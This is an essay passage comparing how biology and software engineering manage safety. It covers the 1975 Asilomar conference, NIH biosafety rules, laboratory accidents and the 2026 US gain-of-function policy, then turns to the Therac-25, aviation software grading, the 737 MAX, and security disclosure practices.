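Most of the chemical industry's safety rules followed an explosion or a leak. Biotechnology is the most common example of a field that acted before an accident. In 1974 molecular biologists suspended some of their own experiments in gene splicing, which joins DNA from different organisms, because they feared it might create new diseases, although nobody had fallen ill from it. The next year they met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed to continue the work under strict rules.

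Biologists did not start with a clean record, though. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) mentions laboratories at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that commemorate scientists who caught fatal diseases at work. Some early polio vaccine had contained SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Much of the containment equipment came from the US Army's biological weapons programme. But in 1974, unusually, the scientists stopped before their new technique had hurt anybody.

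### From a telephone call to federal guidelines

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join genes from SV40 to genes from a bacterium. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop on Long Island, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, called Berg to object. Pollack later spoke of a "pre-Hiroshima condition" and said it would be a disaster if one of the viruses in use turned out to cause cancer in people. After consulting other scientists, Berg made the combined DNA but did not put it into bacteria.

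Pollack's comparison somewhat supports Yonatan Zunger's idea that the atomic bomb taught scientists to imagine the worst, but the habits of the time support it less. Fredrickson, who directed NIH during the later controversy, recalls that many molecular biologists had only rudimentary training in handling dangerous germs. They sucked cultures into glass tubes with just a cotton plug to protect their mouths.

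In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that most worried the group, such as those that might make bacteria more toxic or harder to treat. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Time's *DOOMSDAY* compared the pause to 1939, when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic research that might help Germany.

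About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975, along with lawyers, officials and journalists. The scientists had very little data on the risks. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause, while others thought that would be reckless. On the last evening, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, warned them that they could face lawsuits if their experiments injured anyone, which seems to have made some of them more willing to accept strict rules. The next day they agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions proportionate to the estimated risk.

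NIH turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976. They banned a few experiments, set four levels of physical containment for the rest, and required institutions to set up committees to oversee the work. A university that broke the guidelines could lose its NIH grants, but they were not law, so a company that took no NIH money could ignore them.

### Cambridge makes its own law

Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for some of the riskier permitted work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held a public hearing on the day NIH released its guidelines. In July 1976 the city council called for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, which it later extended. The city also appointed a panel of residents, none of them molecular biologists. After months of testimony, the panel concluded that the research could go ahead with some extra safeguards,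 and in February 1977 the council passed the first American law on gene splicing. Unlike the NIH guidelines, the law applied to all gene-splicing research in the city, regardless of who funded it.

The law did not drive biologists away. Cambridge now has one of the world's largest concentrations of biotechnology companies, although Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would probably have attracted them anyway. The episode shows that people outside a field can learn enough about it to make reasonable rules.

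Elsewhere the argument continued for about five years, with angry hearings, state bills and lawsuits to stop the research. Congress considered more than a dozen bills and passed none. NIH relaxed its guidelines as experience accumulated, and in 1978 it gave the local committees more responsibility and required them to include outsiders. An institutional biosafety committee must now have at least five members, including at least two with no other connection to the institution.

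In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked hundreds of the committees for their minutes and found that some rarely or never met. NIH has since made such inactivity harder to hide. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, NIH planned to publish committee members' names from June 2025 and expected institutions to post the minutes of later meetings online.

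### Matching containment to risk

The lead researcher normally makes the first assessment, in roughly these steps:

1. Identify the organism and its risk group. Group 1 organisms do not normally make healthy adults ill, while those in group 4 cause serious diseases that usually have no treatment.
2. Ask whether any planned genetic change could make the organism more dangerous than its natural relatives.
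3. Consider what people will do with it. Work that sends droplets into the air is riskier, and so is work with large volumes or infected animals.
4. Choose a biosafety level and any extra precautions.
5. Submit the plan to the biosafety committee. For gene-splicing work, the committee must approve riskier experiments before they start. Researchers can begin some lower-risk experiments as soon as they notify the committee, and the safest kinds are exempt.

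The four biosafety levels come from a manual that NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first published in 1984. In general terms they require the following:

| Level | Typical organisms | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless to healthy adults | Open bench, hand-washing, no eating or drinking |
| 2 | Cause disease that is usually treatable, such as salmonella | Restricted access, warning signs, and ventilated cabinets for work that could splash or create a spray |
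| 3 | Can cause serious or fatal disease through the air, such as tuberculosis | All open work in cabinets, two sets of doors, air that flows inwards, health checks for staff |
| 4 | Often fatal and usually untreatable, such as Ebola | Isolated zone, air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets, showers on the way out, treatment of all air and waste |

The same organism can need different containment levels depending on the work. A hospital laboratory may do some tuberculosis tests on a patient's sample at level 2 with extra precautions, but a laboratory that grows the bacteria needs level 3 because far more of them could escape.

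This system is quicker than a chemical engineer's hazard study because a laboratory can adopt a ready-made set of precautions. But a risk group describes the natural organism and may be a poor guide to an altered one. For that reason, NIH asked in its *Request for Comment* (2026) whether risk groups were still a useful starting point.

### Scientists as their own regulators

Critics have long complained that the people who wanted to do the experiments also set the agenda at Asilomar. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), said the meeting focused "on the means, not the ends". It considered whether the techniques were safe, but not the genetic alteration of human beings or possible abuses of the research.

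The meeting also excluded biological weapons. Governments had signed a treaty banning them in 1972, and Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains that many people thought the treaty had largely settled the matter. But the Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Discussing weapons at the meeting might have given biologists an earlier reason to think about misuse, though it would hardly have prevented the leak.

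Another charge is that the scientists were trying to keep lawmakers out. Berg (2004) comes close to admitting this in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. He writes that the participants did not want "the rules for conducting the research to be set by others", and he counts avoiding restrictive national legislation among the benefits. William Fairbairn had a similar hope of avoiding legislation when he set up private boiler inspection in Manchester in 1855.

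Berg answers that a three-day meeting could not cover everything, and that genetic screening, gene therapy and modified crops were still far off, whereas scientists were about to do the experiments under discussion. He also points out that the scientists raised the alarm themselves, against their own interests, and let journalists, who made up more than a tenth of the participants, watch them argue. He thinks this openness won the public's trust.

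The reply is fairly convincing about motives, since people can want both to prevent an epidemic and to avoid regulation by Congress. The effect of the rules is harder to judge. According to Berg, scientists have done hundreds of millions of gene-splicing experiments without documented harm to public health, and most experts now think those who saw no danger in 1975 were right. If so, the precautions did little to prevent disasters. Asilomar is good evidence that a field can slow down for a while and still flourish, but only weak evidence that slowing down saved lives. The record of laboratories handling ordinary dangerous germs is a better test of containment.

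### Anthrax and smallpox at government laboratories

In June 2014, scientists at a high-containment CDC laboratory in Atlanta sent anthrax samples to colleagues in lower-level laboratories, believing the bacteria were dead. Some may have been alive. Dozens of workers may have been exposed, and many took antibiotics, but nobody fell ill. The CDC's own inquiry mainly blamed the lack of a written plan approved by senior staff. Texas Tech also had no procedure for approving larger batches of explosives, but the CDC had helped write the national biosafety manual and had made a similar mistake with anthrax in 2006.

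On 1 July 2014, staff clearing out a Food and Drug Administration cold-storage room on the NIH campus near Washington found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. By international agreement, only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Russia, may keep the virus. At least two of the vials contained live virus, and for decades nobody responsible for smallpox stocks had known they were there.

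That month the CDC also disclosed that it had accidentally sent a dangerous strain of bird flu to another government laboratory, and that its senior managers had learned of it only weeks later. The CDC temporarily closed two laboratories and stopped shipping material from its high-containment laboratories. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an army site in Utah had been mistakenly shipping live anthrax for years. It eventually traced shipments to nearly 200 laboratories.

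The cabinets and airlocks mostly worked in these cases. People carried dangerous material past them because they trusted a label or had lost track of a box. BP's Texas City refinery failed in a similar way: it had sound written procedures but poor information about what was happening. The American biological incidents of 2014, however, caused no known infections, probably partly because of luck.

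### Infections that nobody reports

The review *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a count of 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. The SARS virus, for example, escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China soon after the 2003 epidemic. In that count, 69.3% of the incidents were attributed to procedural errors by laboratory staff. Susan Silbey's warning applies here, because the people who write incident reports may find it easier to blame a technician than a shortage of staff or a badly designed procedure.

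The true number of infections is certainly higher. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* explains that all such lists are incomplete, partly because the original case studies rely on people reporting their own accidents. It can also be hard to tell where somebody caught a disease, since a laboratory worker with salmonella, for example, may have caught it from food.

A rough comparison suggests that published reports miss many laboratory-acquired infections. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* (Siengsanan-Lamont and Blacksell, 2018) found only 27 published reports for the region between 1982 and 2016, or fewer than one a year. Canada has far fewer people and laboratories but requires laboratories to report infections to the government, and *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues,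 2022) describes nine incidents in six years. Most of the people infected were well educated and had years of experience with germs, so inexperience was not the usual problem.

Legal reporting requirements do not always work either. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, from an experiment. Federal law required the university to report the infection promptly, but it waited until the next year, after the Sunshine Project began asking for its records. The CDC suspended the university's work with the most dangerous germs, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million.

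NIH's guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, according to the comparison of current and proposed rules that NIH (2026) published in August. Institutions must immediately report any clear exposure in a level 2 laboratory and any clear or possible exposure at level 3 or 4, and they have 30 days to report other significant accidents. The guidelines do not cover unaltered natural germs, although these have caused most known laboratory infections. NIH's draft replacement would cover them too. Public comment closed on 19 October 2026, and NIH has not yet decided on the final version.

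### How much had biologists thought about misuse?

In the mid-2000s Brian Rappert, a sociologist at the University of Exeter, and Malcolm Dando, an arms-control specialist at the University of Bradford, began holding seminars with life scientists, first in Britain and then abroad. They described published research that could be misused and asked whether scientists should have done the research, whether journals should have published it, and who should decide. More than 2,000 people in over a dozen countries eventually took part.

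Few participants in the early British seminars thought that biological weapons were a serious threat or that their own field was adding to the threat. Few knew about the policy debate on dual-use research or were familiar with the treaty banning biological weapons. Scientists often argued that publishing was right because the information would come out anyway, or that misuse was a matter for governments.

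The participants were not a random sample, and the organisers wanted scientists to learn more about the subject. The scientists may also have been right that most of their work posed little danger. But the seminars took place about thirty years after Asilomar, in a field where everyone learns basic laboratory safety. Like the chemists whose codes of conduct omitted weapons, biologists had learned to prevent accidents without learning much about deliberate harm. Fabio Urbina and his colleagues likewise admitted that they had never considered misuse of their drug-discovery software.

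Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory. Biosafety levels do little to prevent deliberate misuse by people authorised to work in a laboratory.

### High-risk research from 2012 to 2026

American policy on misuse changed sharply after two teams altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between mammals. The teams hoped to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. Critics feared that the altered virus would escape or that someone would copy the work. Flu researchers voluntarily paused this kind of work for a year from January 2012, but unlike the biologists of 1974, they did so after the experiments had been done.

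The government's 2012 policy required federal agencies to look for dangerous projects in the research they funded. A 2014 policy gave universities much of this job. Both concentrated on 15 germs and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. In October 2014, after the accidents at federal laboratories, the White House also paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work on flu and two related coronavirus diseases. In 2017 the White House replaced it with a special review, which only a handful of projects went through.

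A broader policy came out in May 2024 and was due to take effect a year later. COGR, an association of research universities, said it vastly expanded the research that needed review and placed substantial new burdens on institutions. Institutions avoided most of those burdens because on 5 May 2025, the day before the start date, President Trump signed an order to replace the policy and stop federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Two days later NIH stopped accepting new applications for such work, as its *Implementation Update* announced. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) noted that universities had already drawn up procedures for the 2024 policy, and that by 9 May no other agency had told them what to do instead.

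The order allowed 120 days for a replacement, but it took more than 14 months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces all the policies since 2012. It bans federal funding for research that is likely to make a germ or toxin more dangerous in any of seven ways, if serious harm to society could result. Work that might do so needs several checks:

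- The lead researcher must assess the project before applying for money and confirm the result in writing.
- A committee of at least five experts at the institution must weigh the risks and benefits.
- A named official at the institution must certify that the application is accurate, under penalty of law.
- A single independent federal body must review the project before an agency can fund it.

If research unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the lead researcher must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding. Because researchers have an incentive to declare their own work harmless, the federal body may audit up to a quarter of such declarations each year.

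The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the ban would make it harder to prepare for outbreaks, and that the government should spend money on safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Some scientists who wanted stricter rules feared that the vague wording would confuse people about what was allowed, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The old policies relied mainly on lists, which are easy to follow but miss new dangers. The new policy relies on judgement, so two careful committees could reach opposite conclusions about the same project. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria to reduce this problem.

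In mid-November 2026, Harvard Medical School still listed the affected NIH research as paused until NIH issued its own detailed requirements. Some projects have therefore been waiting since 2025. Nobody knows how much danger the pause has prevented or how much useful research it has delayed.

The policy exempts purely computational work from the ban, including software that designs new organisms, unless the work involves a foreign country or organisation on a list of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous organism.

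### Asilomar at fifty

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 conference, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. They discussed weapons this time, as well as artificial intelligence, synthetic cells and the release of engineered organisms into the environment. Over the following months, groups of participants wrote 27 "entreaties" rather than agreeing on one joint statement. Each entreaty needed the support of at least 10% of attendees.

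One entreaty condemned biological weapons. Another suggested grading access to the biological data behind AI models, much as biosafety levels grade laboratories. Rice University cites Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, as an example of why this would be difficult. Its makers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but within a month of the model's publication a user had added such data back and posted the altered model online.

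A 10% threshold lets minority ideas through, so most participants may not have endorsed a given entreaty. The 1975 meeting had a narrow question, and its participants had a stake in the science advancing. Berg predicted in 2004 that the same approach would fail on subjects where people had commercial interests or deep moral disagreements. Although the anniversary meeting invited more people, the old complaint about who gets to decide persisted. During the meeting, the Center for Genetics and Society (2025) reported that 49 organisations and 41 individuals had challenged the democratic legitimacy of any proposals from it.

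### What happens without a federal grant?

Biologists often need approval before they start, and somebody by name has to answer for the work. Most programmers can begin a project without asking anyone, and where AI companies review their own models they usually decide for themselves what the review involves. But much of the American system for biology depends on public money:

| Safeguard | What makes it compulsory | Does it cover privately funded laboratories? |
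|---|---|---|
| Biosafety committee review | Condition of NIH funding | Only at institutions with NIH money, or where local law requires it |
| Federal review of possible gain-of-function research | Condition of federal funding | No |
| Named official for gain-of-function research | Condition of federal funding | Only at institutions with federal life-science money |
| Registration and a named responsible official for listed dangerous germs and toxins | Federal law | Yes |

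The 2026 policy acknowledges that further legislation would be needed to stop privately funded gain-of-function work. A private company can avoid the funding conditions, but a university seldom can, because it depends on federal grants and many of the rules cover all relevant research on its premises. In December 2022 a local official in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse. The warehouse contained an unlicensed laboratory with hundreds of mice and containers labelled with the names of infectious diseases. The laboratory did not rely on research grants, so no funder had ever checked it.

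Rules enforced through grants would also miss most commercial software, since its makers have no grant to lose. Britain has instead legally required laboratories since 1978 to notify the national workplace safety regulator of gene-splicing work, whether a university or a company is paying for it.

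## The view that software is treated carefully where lives depend on it

Defenders of computing reply that dangerous commercial software already has its own rules. For example, a manufacturer cannot sell an airliner until regulators accept its evidence that the flight software is safe. They argue that developers take care where it is needed, and that critics judge the whole field by its low-end apps.

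For *Are We Really Engineers?*, Hillel Wayne, a software consultant, interviewed 17 people who had worked as traditional engineers before becoming software developers. Fifteen considered software engineering to be real engineering, and several thought that programmers idealise the older fields. One had helped design a medical device and lost three months getting its handle right. A former mining engineer said his personal blog had better security than some $100 million mining projects. Wayne concludes that much engineering, like much software, is low-stakes, and that software became subject to stricter rules in areas where it had killed people.

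This view is reasonable and fits the 1991 nuclear definition of safety culture. But all the people Wayne interviewed had chosen to move into software, and none came from aerospace or nuclear engineering. They know a lot about ordinary engineering but less about whether critical software is treated as carefully as critical hardware.

### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine massively overdosed six people in the United States and Canada, killing three of them. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was a state-owned company that also built nuclear reactors. No government body officially investigated the accidents, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, so most of what is known comes from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

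The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired electrons at a target, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the resulting beam. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray mode needed about 100 times the electron current of electron mode. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the machine fired at the X-ray current with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would receive an enormous dose.

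An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if something was out of place. Its computer only made the machine more convenient to use. For the Therac-25, AECL left out many of the interlocks and relied on software checks instead. One programmer had written the software over several years, with very little documentation, and reused code from older machines.

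In a 1983 safety analysis, AECL put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹. It justified neither number. AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the analysis, so the figures apparently covered only hardware faults.

The first known overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia. A 61-year-old woman felt a "red-hot sensation" during treatment after breast cancer surgery, and a technician told her that the machine could not have burned her. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, when a normal treatment was about 200. She lost her breast and the use of her arm. When the physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam, its engineers said it could not.

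Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed each time the machine stopped. The patient died of her cancer that November, but the radiation had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed it replaced. AECL could not reproduce the fault. It guessed that a switch had failed, changed the design, and told hospitals that safety had improved by at least 100,000 times. Canadian regulators and a consultant to the clinic both wanted an independent check on the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one.

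In December 1985 a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns on her hip after treatment with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. The hospital staff x-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. According to Leveson and Turner, the staff did not suspect the machine, partly because its manufacturer had claimed that recent changes made it 100,000 times safer.

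The cause emerged at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, where the operator had learned to type quickly. On 21 March 1986 she typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, moved the cursor up and corrected it. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which her manual did not explain, and a reading that showed it had delivered too little radiation. She pressed the key to proceed. The patient, who had just felt something like an electric shock, was getting off the table when the beam came on again. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken, so she could not see or hear him. He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the machine gave another man a fatal overdose in the same way.

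Fritz Hager, the centre's physicist, worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. The error depended on typing speed, because the machine took about eight seconds to set the magnets that steered the beam. If the operator corrected the mode during those seconds, one part of the program kept the beam settings for X-rays while another moved the turntable to the electron position. The program did not compare the two. The radiation also overwhelmed the detectors, so the screen showed an underdose.

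A different error caused the last overdose, at Yakima in January 1987. The program used a one-byte counter to show that the turntable's position still needed checking, and added one to it on each pass. A byte can hold only 256 values, so on every 256th pass the counter returned to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed "set" at that moment, the beam could fire with the turntable out of place.

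The Therac-20 contained the same editing error as the machine in Tyler, Texas, where the error killed two people. At the University of Chicago, which used a Therac-20 for teaching, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew whenever a new class of students arrived, sometimes three times a week. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, he worked out that the students were triggering the bug by correcting entries in unusual ways. Whenever this happened, the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance.

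In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the Therac-25 defective. AECL eventually added a circuit that cut the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did. Leveson and Turner give much of the credit to the hospitals' own physicists, who found the problems and pressed a slow manufacturer to fix them.

Oversight became stricter, as Wayne says, but only after patients had been treated with a machine that could obviously kill and whose code was barely documented. Reckless programmers were not the main problem. AECL was an engineering company with nuclear experience, and Leveson and Turner observe that people outside the software field are especially inclined to believe that software will not fail.

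### Thirty years later

In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) revisited the causes of the accidents to see what had changed. Machines now record far more of what they do than AECL's did, though companies often collect so much data that they miss the warnings in it. She found little else to praise, as manufacturers were still replacing hardware protection with software, investigators were still blaming operators, and the FDA's regulation of medical software was weak. She had seen new control systems that let an operator switch off the alarms without leaving any sign for the next person.

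Her main complaint is that engineers confuse reliability with safety. A program is reliable if it does what its specification says, but a perfectly reliable program can still kill somebody if the specification overlooked a danger. A program's safety also depends on the machine it controls and the people who use it, as the blown fuses in Chicago showed. A company therefore cannot assume that code with a good record will be safe in a new product.

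Leveson says that nearly all accidents involving software came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. The Therac-25 was an exception. A British study of 34 incidents in industrial control systems, which the IEC (2022) summarises, supports a weaker version of her claim. It traced 44% of the failures mainly to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, and 20% to changes made after the system was in use.

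She is also hostile to calculated probabilities of failure. In every software accident she had studied in 30 years, somebody had used one to show that the accident could not happen. She prefers the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which began after the loss of the Thresher in 1963 and accepts only verifiable evidence. The Navy had been losing a submarine about every three years, and in the next 54 years it lost none that the programme had certified. Submarines also improved in other ways over that time, so the programme may not be the only reason.

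Leveson thought some developers of critical systems had picked up bad habits from web development, such as writing the requirements after the design. She called it malpractice to write safety-critical software before identifying the safety requirements. If she is right, critical software is less separate from casually written software than defenders of this view believe.

### How aviation grades software

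Aviation has the most developed version of that separation. A manufacturer lists the ways each aircraft system could fail and grades each failure by its worst effect. The grade determines how rare the failure must be and how strictly the company must develop the software involved. The probabilities below come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration. The counts of objectives come from *What Is DO-178C?*, a guide by the software vendor Wind River to the main standard for aircraft software.

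| Grade of failure | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | A few people seriously hurt or killed | About 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly more work, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ | D | 26 |

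Software that cannot affect safety if it fails, such as the program that plays films on seat-back screens, has no objectives to meet as long as it cannot interfere with anything else.

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the figure of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, from a target of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal crash, each must occur less than once in a billion flight hours to meet that target.

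Nobody can measure whether a large program meets such a target, because the program has too many possible states to test. The FAA therefore accepts evidence about how the company wrote and checked the software. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out. At level A they must also test every decision in the code thoroughly. For example, if a program allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are turning and the aircraft's weight is on them, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. Wind River counts 30 level A objectives that somebody other than the author must check, compared with 5 at level C.

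The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely. The Therac-25 would have broken this rule, since one programming error could put the full beam on a patient.

### A target for a factory robot

Outside aviation, many industries use a standard called IEC 61508, or versions of it, for systems such as railway signals, crane controls and emergency shutdowns at chemical plants. Engineers give each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). O'Sullivan's *Safety integrity levels* lists the permitted rates of dangerous failure for functions that work continuously, and the last column converts them into years.

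| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

Imagine a robot arm that works beside people all day and night, with a control system that keeps it slow enough not to crush anybody. The factory decides that it can tolerate one death from this arm in 20,000 years. It expects one in ten failures of the speed control to kill someone, so it can accept one failure in 2,000 years. A year has 8,760 hours, which gives:

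1 ÷ (2,000 × 8,760) ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour

The speed control therefore has to meet SIL 3. If the factory had 1,000 of these arms, it could still expect a failure about every two years and a death about every twenty years, so a level that seems very strict for one machine may be too lax for a large fleet.

Testing alone could hardly prove that the arm meets the target. To be 95% confident, the factory would need about three times the target's average interval between failures, or roughly 53 million hours, to pass without a failure. That would take 6,000 years with one arm or six years with all 1,000, and a change to the software could invalidate the earlier results. So this standard, too, prescribes methods, and the number is partly a way of deciding how demanding they should be. Leveson's criticism applies if a company treats the number as a measurement.

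### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea and killed 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa and killed 157. Both had passed through the certification system described above.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. In *We Are Not Special*, Wayne treats this as typical of hardware engineers, who often ask programmers to work around a physical problem because changing code is cheaper. This workaround was dangerous because it acted on a reading from a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. On the Lion Air flight, that sensor was wrong by about 20 degrees. The pilots pulled the nose up,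 and MCAS pushed it down again more than 20 times.

The software did what Boeing had specified, but Boeing had graded the hazard wrongly. It classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The rule against catastrophic single failures therefore did not apply. Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful during development and left it out of pilots' manuals. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and the company later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS.

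In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the Ethiopian crash followed three months later.

Congress changed the certification law in 2020. The FAA's 2024 guidance puts more emphasis on documenting failures and how quickly pilots can respond to them. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) made safety assessment criteria more uniform, including those for flight controls.

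The 737 MAX was a serious failure of the regime, but it is not good evidence that programmers were careless, because managers and safety engineers made the most important decisions. It is hard to find a fatal airliner crash that investigators blamed on a coding mistake in software certified this way. Regulators can also move quickly. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly pitched down, injuring several people. Airbus suspected that solar radiation had corrupted data in a flight-control computer, and within a month regulators ordered airlines to fix about 6,000 aircraft before they carried passengers again. For most, the fix was to return to an older version of the software.

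### Traditions of computing's own

Most programmers never work under such standards, but people in computing have developed safety habits voluntarily. In August 1985, two months after the overdose in Marietta, the computer scientist Peter Neumann started the RISKS forum, an electronic digest in which readers report and discuss computer failures in systems ranging from aircraft to automatic doors. The forum works somewhat like a near-miss system for a whole profession, although nobody has to report anything and no company has to respond.

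Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility grew out of discussions among researchers in California in 1981, mainly about nuclear war. It became best known for opposing President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. Its members argued that nobody could trust the software, because the first realistic test would be an actual attack. David Parnas, a leading software engineer, resigned from a government advisory panel on the project in 1985 for similar reasons. So some computer scientists did have the argument about weapons that Yonatan Zunger says their field missed, but it did not last as it did among physicists. The organisation dissolved in 2013, and a 2024 column in Communications of the ACM called for one of computing's professional societies to take up its work.

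Security specialists have built something more durable. In November 1988 a program written by a graduate student, Robert Morris, spread out of control and disabled perhaps a tenth of the computers on the internet. The US government responded by funding a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate reports of security flaws. The usual procedure, coordinated disclosure, now goes like this:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and tells the maker privately.
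2. They agree on a deadline, or the researcher sets one. Google's security team normally allows 90 days.
3. The maker writes a correction and sends it to users.
4. The researcher publishes the details, sometimes after a further delay so that users can install the correction.

The deadline matters because companies used to ignore private reports or threaten the people who made them. Publication can also help attackers, who read the details too. In March 2017 the makers of Struts, a free web tool, released a fix for a serious flaw. The credit agency Equifax failed to install it, and attackers used the flaw to steal data on about 147 million people.

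In computing, outsiders routinely search for weaknesses in a company's product, tell the company and then publish. Chemists have no comparable routine. The practice also involves thinking about misuse, which most chemists' codes of conduct left out until recently. But it covers flaws that let an attacker in, and does little about products that harm people while working as designed.

John Allspaw, an engineering manager at the online shop Etsy, popularised blameless reviews of accidents among web companies in 2012, borrowing from research on aviation and medicine. After an outage, the people involved write down what happened, what they knew at each point and why their actions made sense to them. The company promises not to punish them for an honest account, and assigns someone to each repair. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which stores other companies' code, deleted the wrong database,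 and the staff discovered that none of their backup methods had worked properly. GitLab broadcast the recovery live and published a detailed account. BP's Texas City refinery, by comparison, did not investigate eight earlier releases from the same chimney.

The contrast makes software look slightly better than it is. A company can be candid about lost data more easily than about deaths, which bring prosecutions and lawsuits. The reviews are also voluntary, and they usually report minutes of downtime rather than what happened to the people who depended on the service.

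### Code that ends up in the wrong place

The main objection to this view is that it assumes people know in advance which software is critical. Software is easy to copy, and people use general-purpose programs in ways their developers never considered. In December 2021 security researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a free tool that records what a program does. It was running on hundreds of millions of devices, but the few volunteers who maintained it had no reason to think they were writing critical software.

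The American security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of an attack. Part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. Early on 19 July 2024, the company sent its customers a small file of new detection rules. Falcon supplied the rules with 20 pieces of data, but one rule required a twenty-first, so Falcon read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then many machines could no longer start normally, and staff had to repair them by hand.

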